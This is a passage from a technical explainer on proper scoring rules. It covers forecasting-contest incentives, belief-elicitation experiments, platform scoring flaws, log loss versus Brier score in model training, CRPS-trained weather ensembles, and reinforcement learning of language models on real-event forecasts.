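A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Honest reporting is strictly the best strategy only if contestants believe the questions are independent, which would be doubtful for ten questions about the same election.

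I-ELF also needs a great many questions. Suppose that the best of 100 contestants has an average reward of 0.9 and all the others have 0.8. The best one wins each lottery with a chance of 1.1%, against 1.0% for each of the others, so the difference shows only over a long series of lotteries. *WOMAC* cites a result by Frongillo and colleagues that the number of questions needed grows as n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. Apart from constant factors, I-ELF would need 100 times as many questions as the ordinary contest when there are 100 contestants. Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise that adds random noise to the choice of winner. It needs only about log n questions, but contestants are only approximately honest. According to *WOMAC*, no meaningful competition is known to have used either mechanism, partly because of the randomness. A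 forecaster who has worked for months may not accept losing a draw to someone with a worse score.

### Scoring against the best peers

*WOMAC*, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", proposes scoring forecasts against an estimate of the probability instead of the outcome, without a lottery. To score Ida on a question, the organiser finds the other contestants who did best on the remaining questions and averages their forecasts for this one. Ida's score is the squared difference between her forecast and that average. The organiser repeats this for every contestant and question, and the lowest total wins.

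Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88. If the best peers said 4% on average, the new score is 0.0004, the square of the 0.02 difference between the forecasts. Under the new score, bad luck on unlikely events matters much less, and so do the lucky guesses that win large tournaments.

*WOMAC* tested the method on two past competitions: a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 50 questions and 1,683 people who had answered them all, and a US government research tournament, with 58 questions and 304 people. It scored everyone on random sets of 5 to 40 questions, using both the new method and ordinary Brier scores, and compared the results with their Brier scores on ten other questions. In both competitions, the new scores predicted Brier scores on those ten questions better than Brier scores from the first set did. Averaging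 about the top 5% of peers worked best, though the exact share made little difference.

This is good evidence that the method measures skill more efficiently. People made these forecasts under other rules, so the data can't show how they would behave under this method. The theory doesn't settle that either. *WOMAC* proves that, under certain assumptions, honesty is each contestant's best response to honest rivals when the organiser scores them against the true probabilities, but it doesn't prove this for scores against the peer average.

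Scoring people against the best peers penalizes anyone who knows something those peers don't. If the peers say 40% and Ida has good reason to say 95%, her score is 0.55² = 0.30 even if the event happens, whereas her Brier score would be 0.0025. She would get a better score by reporting what she expects them to say. *WOMAC* answers a related worry, that people will just predict each other's predictions, by pointing out that outcomes determine which peers count. That keeps weak forecasters out of the reference but doesn't help someone with private information.

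### Paying for a forecast without a contest

Paying each person according to their own score removes the rivalry, but the payment is still a gamble. Suppose a forecaster receives a share 1 − (q − y)² of $8 and believes that an event has an 80% chance. An honest report pays $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. Reporting 70% pays $7.28 or $4.08, which is slightly less on average but more in the worse case. An extra dollar matters more to a risk-averse person when they have less, so they may prefer to report 70%. Someone who values money by its square root would do best to report about 74%. Risk aversion therefore moves reports towards 50%, the only report that pays the same amount either way.

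Hossain and Okui proposed a cure in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of a payment. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the squared error is smaller. Since there are only two possible results, a forecaster who prefers the prize to nothing should simply maximise the chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. The table gives the chances for someone who believes 80%:

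| Report | Chance of prize if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The rule became popular with experimental economists. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under it. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10. They then stated how likely the red urn was, for a chance to win $8. The right answer was the number they had just read, so the researchers could count any other answer as a false report.

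All participants heard that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning. The groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned. One group saw the chances of winning for every possible report. Another saw these and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third saw no numbers.

| Information about the chances of winning | False reports | False reports when the right answer wasn't 50% |
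|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Most of the increase came from answers that moved towards 50%. When the right answer was not 50%, such answers made up 28.3% of reports in the fully informed group and 5.8% in the group without numbers. Another group started without numbers and learned its chances of winning only from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

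Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of the prize by one percentage point but raises it by 15 points in the unlucky case. Some people may prefer that protection or fail to weigh the two cases correctly. One participant explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. The calculator helped somewhat, so faulty arithmetic is probably part of the reason for the false reports. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be, because participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their false reports.

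The distortion can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which men were more overconfident than women about their performance, which helped to explain why more men chose to compete. They found the same gap in confidence when participants were given no numbers about the payments, but not when participants were given full details. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from the urn experiment and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This supports the original analysis but doesn't show whether other groups would behave the same way.

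The practical lesson for experimenters is to tell participants that honesty is best and offer the formula on request. Only one of the 60 participants in the group without numbers asked for it. This approach works only while participants trust the experimenter, and a public website that has to publish its rules can't use it.

### What platform rules encourage

Forecasting sites also have to decide which questions count towards a person's score, and for how long. Sempere and Lawsen examined the 2021 rules of several sites and found that each choice could reward something other than accuracy.

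Ranking people by their average Brier score encourages them to avoid hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen it whatever happens. Subtracting the crowd's score helps adjust for difficulty but discourages people from correcting a crowd that is nearly right. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, saying 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025, which may reduce a good forecaster's average improvement.

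Adding up scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions, but it rewards copying. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.16 and the other two average 0.20, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.40. The average forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, so a person who copies it on hundreds of questions steadily gains points. In 2021, at least one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had been less accurate per question than the site's community forecast. Copying also makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, since people who copy rarely come back to update.

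Metaculus now uses the peer scores described earlier, but they haven't removed the incentive. In the example with reports of 70%, 60% and 50%, the person in the middle gained points whether the event happened or not. As one remedy, Sempere and Lawsen suggest automatically entering the crowd's forecast for every question a person skips. Nobody would then gain by skipping hard questions or copying the crowd by hand, but people who forecast early would get no special credit.

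The timing of forecasts causes a larger distortion. In 2021, GJ Open and other sites that ran on the same software averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days until the question resolved. Suppose a question is open for a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes and the forecast q for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 of 52 weeks, and the forecaster can say 0% for the rest. The expected score is therefore

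0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest at q = 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%.

Dividing by the question's full scheduled length, even if the question closes early, fixes this. The first term then also gets the factor 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus already did this in 2021, but the change confused new users, who were surprised to earn so little from questions that resolved early. Good Judgment, which runs GJ Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw. It said that it had raised the problem during the government tournament in which the superforecasters emerged, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The platform its superforecasters used had a proper rule.

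Some forecasters exploit the timing of scores even when the formula has no flaw. A forecaster in the top 1% on another site, CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies that a "yes" would bring many points soon, while a "no" could come only years later, when the forecaster probably wouldn't care about the score any more.

Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. A forecaster who posts a useful article helps every rival who reads it. In a Metaculus tournament with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers had to require at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less after realising it was better not to share. Eight of the site's top ten had left comments on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast, though nobody knows how much they would have written without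 a ranking. The forum post *challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that a ranking may also lead those near the bottom to stop forecasting, even though their forecasts still contain useful information.

Sempere and Lawsen propose paying people partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, so that forecasters raise their own reward by helping others. This works only if each forecaster is paid that reward directly. If the organiser uses the rewards to divide a fixed prize, any gain for one forecaster is again a loss for the others. But without a fixed prize, sponsors can't know in advance how much they will have to pay.

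## Scoring rules as loss functions

Rivalry and dislike of risk, which gave the people in the last section reasons to misreport their beliefs, play no part when an algorithm fits a model to past data. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs such as air pressure and humidity into a probability q. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, score the model's forecast for each one and average the scores. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize this average, called the loss.

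The training data contain outcomes, recorded as 0 or 1, but not the true probabilities. The model learns probabilities because it has to give similar forecasts to cases with similar inputs. Suppose 1,000 past days had almost the same pressure and humidity, and it rained on 300 of them. If the model forecasts the same probability of rain, q, for all of them, raising q reduces the loss on wet days and increases it on dry days. Under a strictly proper loss, the total is lowest when q is 30%.

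Waghmare and Ziegel state that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, a strictly proper loss is lowest when the forecast for each set of inputs equals the probability of the event given those inputs, and that only strictly proper losses guarantee this. Minimising the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

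### One step of training

Most models for yes-or-no questions first compute a number z, the logit, which can take any value. They then convert it into a probability:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of −4.6 gives 1%. The training algorithm needs the slope of the loss with respect to z, also called the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when z rises slightly. The slope of q itself is q(1 − q). If the event happens, the log loss is −ln q, whose slope with respect to q is −1/q, so its slope with respect to z is −(1/q) × q(1 − q) = q − 1. If the event doesn't happen, the same calculation gives q. One formula covers both cases, and the Brier score's slope of 2(q − y) converts in the same way:

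log loss: q − y

Brier score: 2(q − y)q(1 − q).

Suppose a rain model has the logit z = wx + b, where x is a humidity reading, w = 0.5 and b = −1. On a day with x = 2, z is 0, so the forecast is 50%. It rains. The slope of the log loss is −0.5 for z, so it is −0.5 × 2 = −1 for w and −0.5 for b. The algorithm multiplies each slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 0.6 and b to −0.95, and the forecast for the same humidity becomes 56%. Under the Brier score, the slope for z is only −0.25, and the same learning rate raises the forecast to 53%.

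After a confident mistake the two losses differ much more. The table gives the slopes for an event that happened:

| Forecast | Slope of log loss | Slope of Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10 | −0.018 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 33% | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| 10% | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| 1% | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 0.01% | −1.00 | −0.0002 |

When an event happens, training on the Brier score corrects a forecast of 1% about as much as a forecast of 90%. If the event happens every time, a model that starts at 1% takes about ten times as many small steps to reach 50% under the Brier score as under log loss. A model that starts at 0.1% takes about 65 times as many.

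At a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is steep enough with respect to q, with a slope of −1.98. But near 0 even a large change in the logit hardly changes the probability, so the slope with respect to the logit is smaller by a factor of q(1 − q), at only −0.02. The log loss has a slope of −100 with respect to q at the same point, which is large enough to offset this factor.

Composite-loss theory, which *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) outlines, therefore separates the choice of proper loss from the choice of formula that converts a model's output into a probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes an output scale for each proper loss on which the slope of the loss is q − y. The output on this scale equals the loss if the event doesn't happen minus the loss if it does. For log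 loss, this is ln(q/(1 − q)), the logit. For the Brier score, it is q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1, which is linear in q. A model with that output would get a full correction after a confident mistake, but nothing would keep its probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Why log loss is the usual choice

Language models do most of their training on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 256,000. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so training applies the log rule at every position in the text.

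The Brier score's weak corrections would seriously hinder the training of a language model. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly, so with 32,000 tokens the right one gets about 0.003%. The slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is then about −1 under log loss and −0.00006 under the Brier score. A much higher learning rate would compensate at first, but the steps would become far too large once the probabilities had grown. Classifiers with many categories have a milder form of the same problem.

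The Brier score's weak response is an advantage when the model is right and the recorded outcome is wrong. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" by mistake, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 1%. The log loss is 4.6, and training pushes the model towards the wrong label almost as strongly as it can. With the Brier score, the logit hardly moves, so one bad label has little influence. The score also can't exceed 1 on the short scale, so no single case can make the average infinite. But if 2% of all cat photographs are labelled "dog", both losses are lowest when the model gives "dog" 2%, because the average of a proper loss is lowest when the forecasts match the frequencies in the data, mistakes included.

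*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* reports that researchers have also trained language models with proper scores other than the log score. The log score can't be used to train a model that generates text but can't compute its probability. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built one such model, which predicts a list of numbers representing several tokens at once, four in one version. They trained it with a strictly proper score that needs only samples, and proposed a measure called BrierLM to compare it with ordinary models.

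BrierLM starts from the Brier score written as a reward, without the constant. This reward is twice the probability of the actual next token, minus the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities. Two independent samples from the model give an unbiased estimate of the reward, which is the number of samples that match the actual token, minus 1 if the samples match each other. The estimate is unbiased because each sample matches the actual token with that token's probability, and the two samples match each other with probability equal to the sum of squares.

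Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first one comes next. The exact score is 1.2 − 0.46 = 0.74. The estimate from two samples is 1 if at least one is right (84% probability), −1 if both are the same wrong token (10%), and 0 otherwise. Its average is also 0.74. The log score can't be estimated this way, because the estimate would be infinite whenever no sample matched the token that came next.

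Shao and colleagues apply the estimate to sequences of one to four tokens. Their measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the four results, multiplied by 100. On ordinary models, for which they could compute both measures, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss. The correlation is negative because better models have a higher BrierLM but a lower log loss. This is encouraging, but the comparison used similar models at different stages of training, and almost any sensible measure improves as training goes on. It is weaker evidence of how BrierLM would rank two models of different designs.

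### What a low loss guarantees

Real models can represent only some relationships between inputs and probabilities, and they learn from limited data. Minimising a proper loss may therefore leave a model badly calibrated, even though the true probabilities would have the lowest loss.

Błasiok and colleagues give an example with an event that happens half the time. When it doesn't happen, an input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 1. When it does, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 3. So the event never happens if x is below −1, always happens if x is above 1, and happens half the time in between. Logistic regression makes the logit a straight-line function of x, so its predictions follow a smooth S-shaped curve unless the line is flat. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and about 90% at x = 1.5, where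 the event is certain. More data wouldn't correct these errors. With a slope of zero, the model would predict 50% for every x, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

They also found when a low loss does bring calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction that depends only on the forecast, such as replacing every 95% with 80%, lowers its expected loss. This follows because miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration lowers the loss.

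Real models meet this condition only approximately, so Błasiok and colleagues proved a version with numbers. It considers gradual corrections η(q), which never change faster than q does. The gap is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that adding such a correction to the forecasts can achieve. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible average of (y − q)η(q), with η kept between −1 and 1. Then

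(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The first inequality follows from expanding a square. Adding βη(q) to every forecast changes the expected Brier score by

−2β × average of (y − q)η(q) + β² × average of η(q)².

If β equals the first average, the first term is −2β² and the second is at most β², so the score falls by at least β². (If a corrected forecast falls outside 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end only improves the score.) Therefore, if no gradual correction can improve a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, the model's smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss when the corrections are applied to the logit.

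Deep neural networks plausibly meet the condition, because a few extra layers can make a gradual correction. If such a correction could still lower the loss noticeably, training would probably have already made it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this explanation informally, since nobody has proved that training works this way. A model that always gives the base rate also meets the condition, so meeting it doesn't guarantee discrimination.

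The condition also refers to the expected loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on the cases in the data. A large network can memorise a small data set. Once it puts every training case on the right side of 50%, it can keep lowering the log loss by making its logits larger, until it gives nearly 100% to every recorded outcome. These forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated on the training cases. Suppose the overfitted network then answers new yes-or-no questions with 99.9% confidence but is right 90% of the time. Its log loss on them is 0.69, the same as for saying 50% every time, whereas a confidence of 90% would have scored 0.33.

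Developers detect overfitting by measuring the loss on held-out cases, which they don't use to adjust the parameters. They can stop training when this loss stops falling, or use the held-out cases to fit a simple correction afterwards. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by 3.1 would turn a forecast of 99.9% into 90%. Błasiok and colleagues think overfitting explains the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which developers trained to fit small data sets perfectly. Many large language models go through their enormous training data only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

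### Weather models trained on the CRPS

The first machine-learned weather models to rival physics-based ones produced a single forecast, and their developers trained them on squared error. Their forecasts become more blurred further ahead, and Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trace this to the loss. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that puts the storm in A has no error if the storm hits A. If it hits B, the forecast is wrong by 20 in both towns and the squared error is 20² + 20² = 800, so the expected error is 400. A forecast of 10 metres per second in both towns has an error of 10² + 10² = 200 in either case, so it has the lower expected loss, although it describes weather that can't occur. Training on squared error leads to an honest probability when the outcome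 is 0 or 1, but only to the average for a quantity such as wind speed.

An ensemble can represent both possibilities. It is a set of forecasts, called members, and the share of members with a storm in A is the probability of a storm in A. The AIFS-CRPS model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), creates members by feeding different random numbers into the same network. Its loss is based on the CRPS, the score for numerical forecasts described earlier, which for an ensemble can be written as

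CRPS = (average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members).

In the earlier example, the forecast gave equal chances to 10 mm and 20 mm of rain, and 12 mm fell. The members are 2 mm and 8 mm from the outcome, an average of 5 mm. The average distance between members is also 5 mm, counting all four pairs, including each member with itself. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, as before. The first term moves the members towards the outcome during training, and the second keeps them from all converging on a single value.

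Running many members during training takes a lot of computing resources, so ECMWF trained its higher-resolution version with two. The ordinary CRPS includes pairs of a member with itself, which have a distance of 0, and with so few members these pairs make the spread count for too little. If the true distribution is a bell curve, a model that draws two members from its own bell curve gets the best expected score when its standard deviation is only 38% of the correct one. The fair CRPS leaves those pairs out, so the correct spread gives the best expected score even with two members. But if one of the two matches the outcome exactly, the fair score is zero wherever the other one lies. ECMWF therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, called the almost fair CRPS.

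The model was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017, and later on ECMWF's operational data. Training began with six-hour forecasts, then moved to chains of these steps up to 72 hours. In tests on 2024 weather, the model scored 5% to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most quantities above the surface, and individual members had no visible blurring. It did worse in the stratosphere. In the higher-resolution version, the loss weighted errors in proportion to air pressure, so an error at a tenth of surface pressure counted a tenth as much as one near the ground. Properness doesn't determine these weights, and a limited model does best where they are large.

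The system, now named AIFS ENS, went into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25%. They also report that the ensemble was too spread out for several quantities and produced traces of rain in deserts. When a storm brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rainfall. AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably in part because of its coarser grid.

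### Scoring one location at a time

The loss of AIFS-CRPS scores each location separately and averages the results. Suppose two towns in a valley each have a 50% chance of rain, and it always rains in both or neither. An ensemble with the right chance for each town gets the same expected score whether it predicts rain in the two towns together or independently. But the ensemble's chance of rain in both towns at once is 50% in the first case and 25% in the second, which matters for forecasting the height of the river.

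In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated the problem with sine waves of equal height and random position. The average CRPS did not depend on the wavelength of the ensemble's waves, because the values at any one point have the same distribution for every wavelength. They proposed splitting each weather map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and scoring these separately. When they split the sine waves into three levels of detail, the loss was lowest at the correct wavelength. When they trained AIFS-CRPS with two levels, its forecast skill stayed the same, and its maps had less of the spurious small-scale variation that the original loss had allowed.

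Google DeepMind's functional generative networks (FGN) address the problem through the network's design. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained FGN on the fair CRPS at each location, also with two members. Each forecast step contains 87 million values, but for a given network and starting state, all the variation in a step comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe. The members can therefore differ only in coordinated ways. Alet and colleagues suspect that, under this restriction, the easiest way to score well everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places is related.

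On 2023 weather, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, for 99.9% of the combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead, by 6.5% on average. For averages over whole regions, which the training loss didn't score, it was 8.7% better. Its average cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, though part of this gain came from its shorter time steps. FGN is a larger model, but a stripped-down version also beat GenCast in almost every comparison, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. The design doesn't guarantee that the relationships between places are right. Some FGN maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid, possibly because 32 numbers link neighbouring points too closely.

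The energy score is strictly proper for whole maps. It has the same form as the CRPS but measures the distance between entire maps instead of single values. (Shao and colleagues used it to train their language model.) *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) describes a preliminary study with a coarse grid that compared three losses: the almost fair CRPS, the energy score for the whole globe, and an energy score for each point and its neighbours with a small global term added. Forecast skill was broadly similar, though in the tropics the local energy score did somewhat better and the global one somewhat worse. In a second set of tests, every loss that explicitly separated large and small scales made the maps more realistic. The differences probably depend mostly on how much weight each loss gives to each scale, so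 those weights need to be chosen well even when the loss is strictly proper for the whole map.

ECMWF now trains its operational AIFS ensemble with a multi-scale loss. According to *AIFS ENS v2*, ECMWF's documentation of the current model, the second version replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days. The upgrade also showed how much a trained model depends on its inputs resembling its training data. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, which ECMWF was also about to change. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new starting conditions raised the old version's errors in surface air temperature by up to 20%. Further training on data from the changed system removed the problem, apart from a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic, where few winter data were available.

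## Rewarding language models for forecasts of real events

The weather models in the last section output numbers, so an algorithm can compute how each parameter affects the loss. A language model usually forecasts an election or a football match by reasoning in text, sometimes after searching the news, and then writing a probability. Developers can train this whole process by rewarding the finished response based on the Brier score of its probability.

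### One question through the training loop

*Forecasting with RL*, an open training recipe from Thinking Machines, a company that runs a model-training service, includes a typical example. In July 2025, a prediction market asked whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain. The prompt contains the question, its resolution rule, the closing time and summaries of six sources that were available the day before the market closed. It leaves out the market price and the outcome.

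The developers know that Real Madrid did not win, but that result should not be available to the model. The event therefore has to happen after the model's training data ends, and every source has to date from before the forecast. Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Output from the recipe's default model, Qwen3.8-27B, has reportedly put its knowledge cutoff in early 2025, but the model's developer hasn't confirmed this. A single misdated article can also reveal the result.

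The model then produces 32 rollouts for the question, each with some reasoning and a probability. Suppose four of them contain the forecasts below. The outcome is 0, so each reward −(q − y)² is −q². The average reward is −0.235, and each rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average.

| Forecast | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.195 |
| 40% | −0.16 | +0.075 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.015 |
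| 70% | −0.49 | −0.255 |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. It makes every token in the first two rollouts a little more likely and every token in the last two a little less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This applies to the reasoning as well as to the number at the end. (The original form of GRPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Most of the developers in this section leave that step out because it can drive forecasts towards 0% and 100%, as a later section explains.)

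The recipe trains on 1,024 questions twice, 16 per step. On 256 questions about later events, the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.200 to 0.171, and that of a larger model, GLM-5.3, fell from 0.205 to 0.153. Always forecasting the base rate of the training questions would have scored 0.229. Progress was uneven, and Qwen's score was back up to 0.193 three quarters of the way through training.

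### Why a written number needs reinforcement learning

A language model writes "40%" by sampling tokens one at a time from its own probabilities. A tiny change in the parameters makes some responses slightly more likely and others slightly less, but it doesn't turn that 40% into 39.9%. The slope of the Brier score, 2(q − y) for forecast q and outcome y, shows whether a higher or lower forecast would have scored better, but the training algorithm can't trace that slope back through the random choice of tokens to the parameters.

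It can, however, compute how each parameter affects the probability of a whole response. Let π(o) be the probability that the model produces rollout o, and R(o) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of π(o)R(o) over all possible rollouts. Its slope with respect to the parameters, written ∇, is

Σ R(o)∇π(o) = Σ π(o) × R(o)∇ln π(o).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's rollouts, so the algorithm can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled rollout, the algorithm multiplies the reward by the slope of the rollout's log probability, which means it doesn't have to compute the slope of the reward.

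Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts always add up to 1 and their slopes therefore add up to zero. Subtracting the average reward of the sampled group does change the average update, because each rollout's own reward is part of that average. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts, and keeps its direction. With 32 rollouts, the update is about 3% smaller.

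Some models assign a probability to each possible answer directly, without writing it out as text. An algorithm can then either differentiate the Brier score or use a reward, and the two methods can agree on average. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short proof, and credit the observation to the developer of an open-source model. Let qₐ be the model's probability for option a, and let cₐ be 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities and receives the reward cₐ − qₐ. The average update is

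Σ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ = Σ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½∇ Σ (qₐ − cₐ)².

The first step holds because q∇ln q = ∇q, and the algorithm treats the reward as a constant. The result is half the negative gradient of the Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale. For a yes-or-no question, this equals the negative gradient of the short version.

If the model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the first is correct, picking the first earns a reward of 0.4, and picking one of the others earns −0.3 or −0.1. A single pick gives only a rough estimate of the slope, while differentiating the score gives it exactly. Antunes and colleagues, who build classifiers for court documents, therefore differentiate the score whenever they know the right label. They consider reinforcement learning the right tool when the system gets feedback only on the option it chose. For example, sending a document to the wrong office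 reveals that the choice was wrong, but not which office was right.

For forecasts of real events, the outcome is known for every option. Reinforcement learning is still needed to train the text the model writes before its probability, because the model has to learn what to search for and how to reason about what it finds.

### How one outcome can teach a probability

A single outcome often favours the less accurate rollout, but the average over many outcomes favours the more accurate one. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and some rollouts forecast 30% while others forecast 10%. The event doesn't happen 70% of the time, and the update then favours the 10% rollouts by 0.08. When the event does happen, the update favours the 30% rollouts by 0.32. The 30% rollouts do better on average because their lead is four times as large, while the outcome that favours the 10% rollouts is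 only about 2.3 times as likely.

Reducing this noise requires more questions. Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't help, because they all share the same outcome. Repeating old questions adds no new outcomes, and it can teach the model what happened instead of how to forecast.

### Training with evidence collected in advance

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was −(q − y)², or −1 if the response contained no valid probability. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because repeated passes had led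 to severe overfitting. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles and similar sources.

All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved. Turtel and colleagues also excluded questions whose scheduled closing dates had not yet passed when they assembled the test set. A question such as "Will this happen by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so including those that had already resolved would have revealed something about the answers. They used another model to find and remove questions with headlines from after the forecast date.

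| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of that gain may come from combining seven forecasts, which usually improves accuracy even without training. The version trained on only 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The lead over o1, a much larger model, was statistically significant, but only narrowly.

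Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets on all the test questions. If a model's forecast was above the market price, the model bought one share that paid $1 if the answer was yes. If the forecast was below the price, the model bet on no. Each bet cost one cent more than the quoted price to allow for fees. The trained model spent $433 and made a profit of $52, while o1 made $39.

A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still make money from it, because a bet of fixed size depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. Suppose the market's probability is 50%, the true probability is 60% and the model's forecast is 95%. The forecast is much further from the truth than the market's probability, but the model buys a share worth 60 cents on average for 51 cents. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market's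 probability was close to 0% or 100%, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance.

The simulation is weak evidence that training taught the model to beat the market. Every model in the comparison made a profit, including the untrained one, so some of the gain was available without training. The bets were also hypothetical, and a real trader can't always buy at the last quoted price.

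The forecasting company Mantic trained a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and described the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines. Each of the roughly 10,000 training questions asked whether something would happen before a certain date. Mantic's research agents had collected the evidence for each question beforehand. The model then produced several scenarios for when the event might happen, each with a weight and a spread of dates, and Mantic's software calculated the probability from these.

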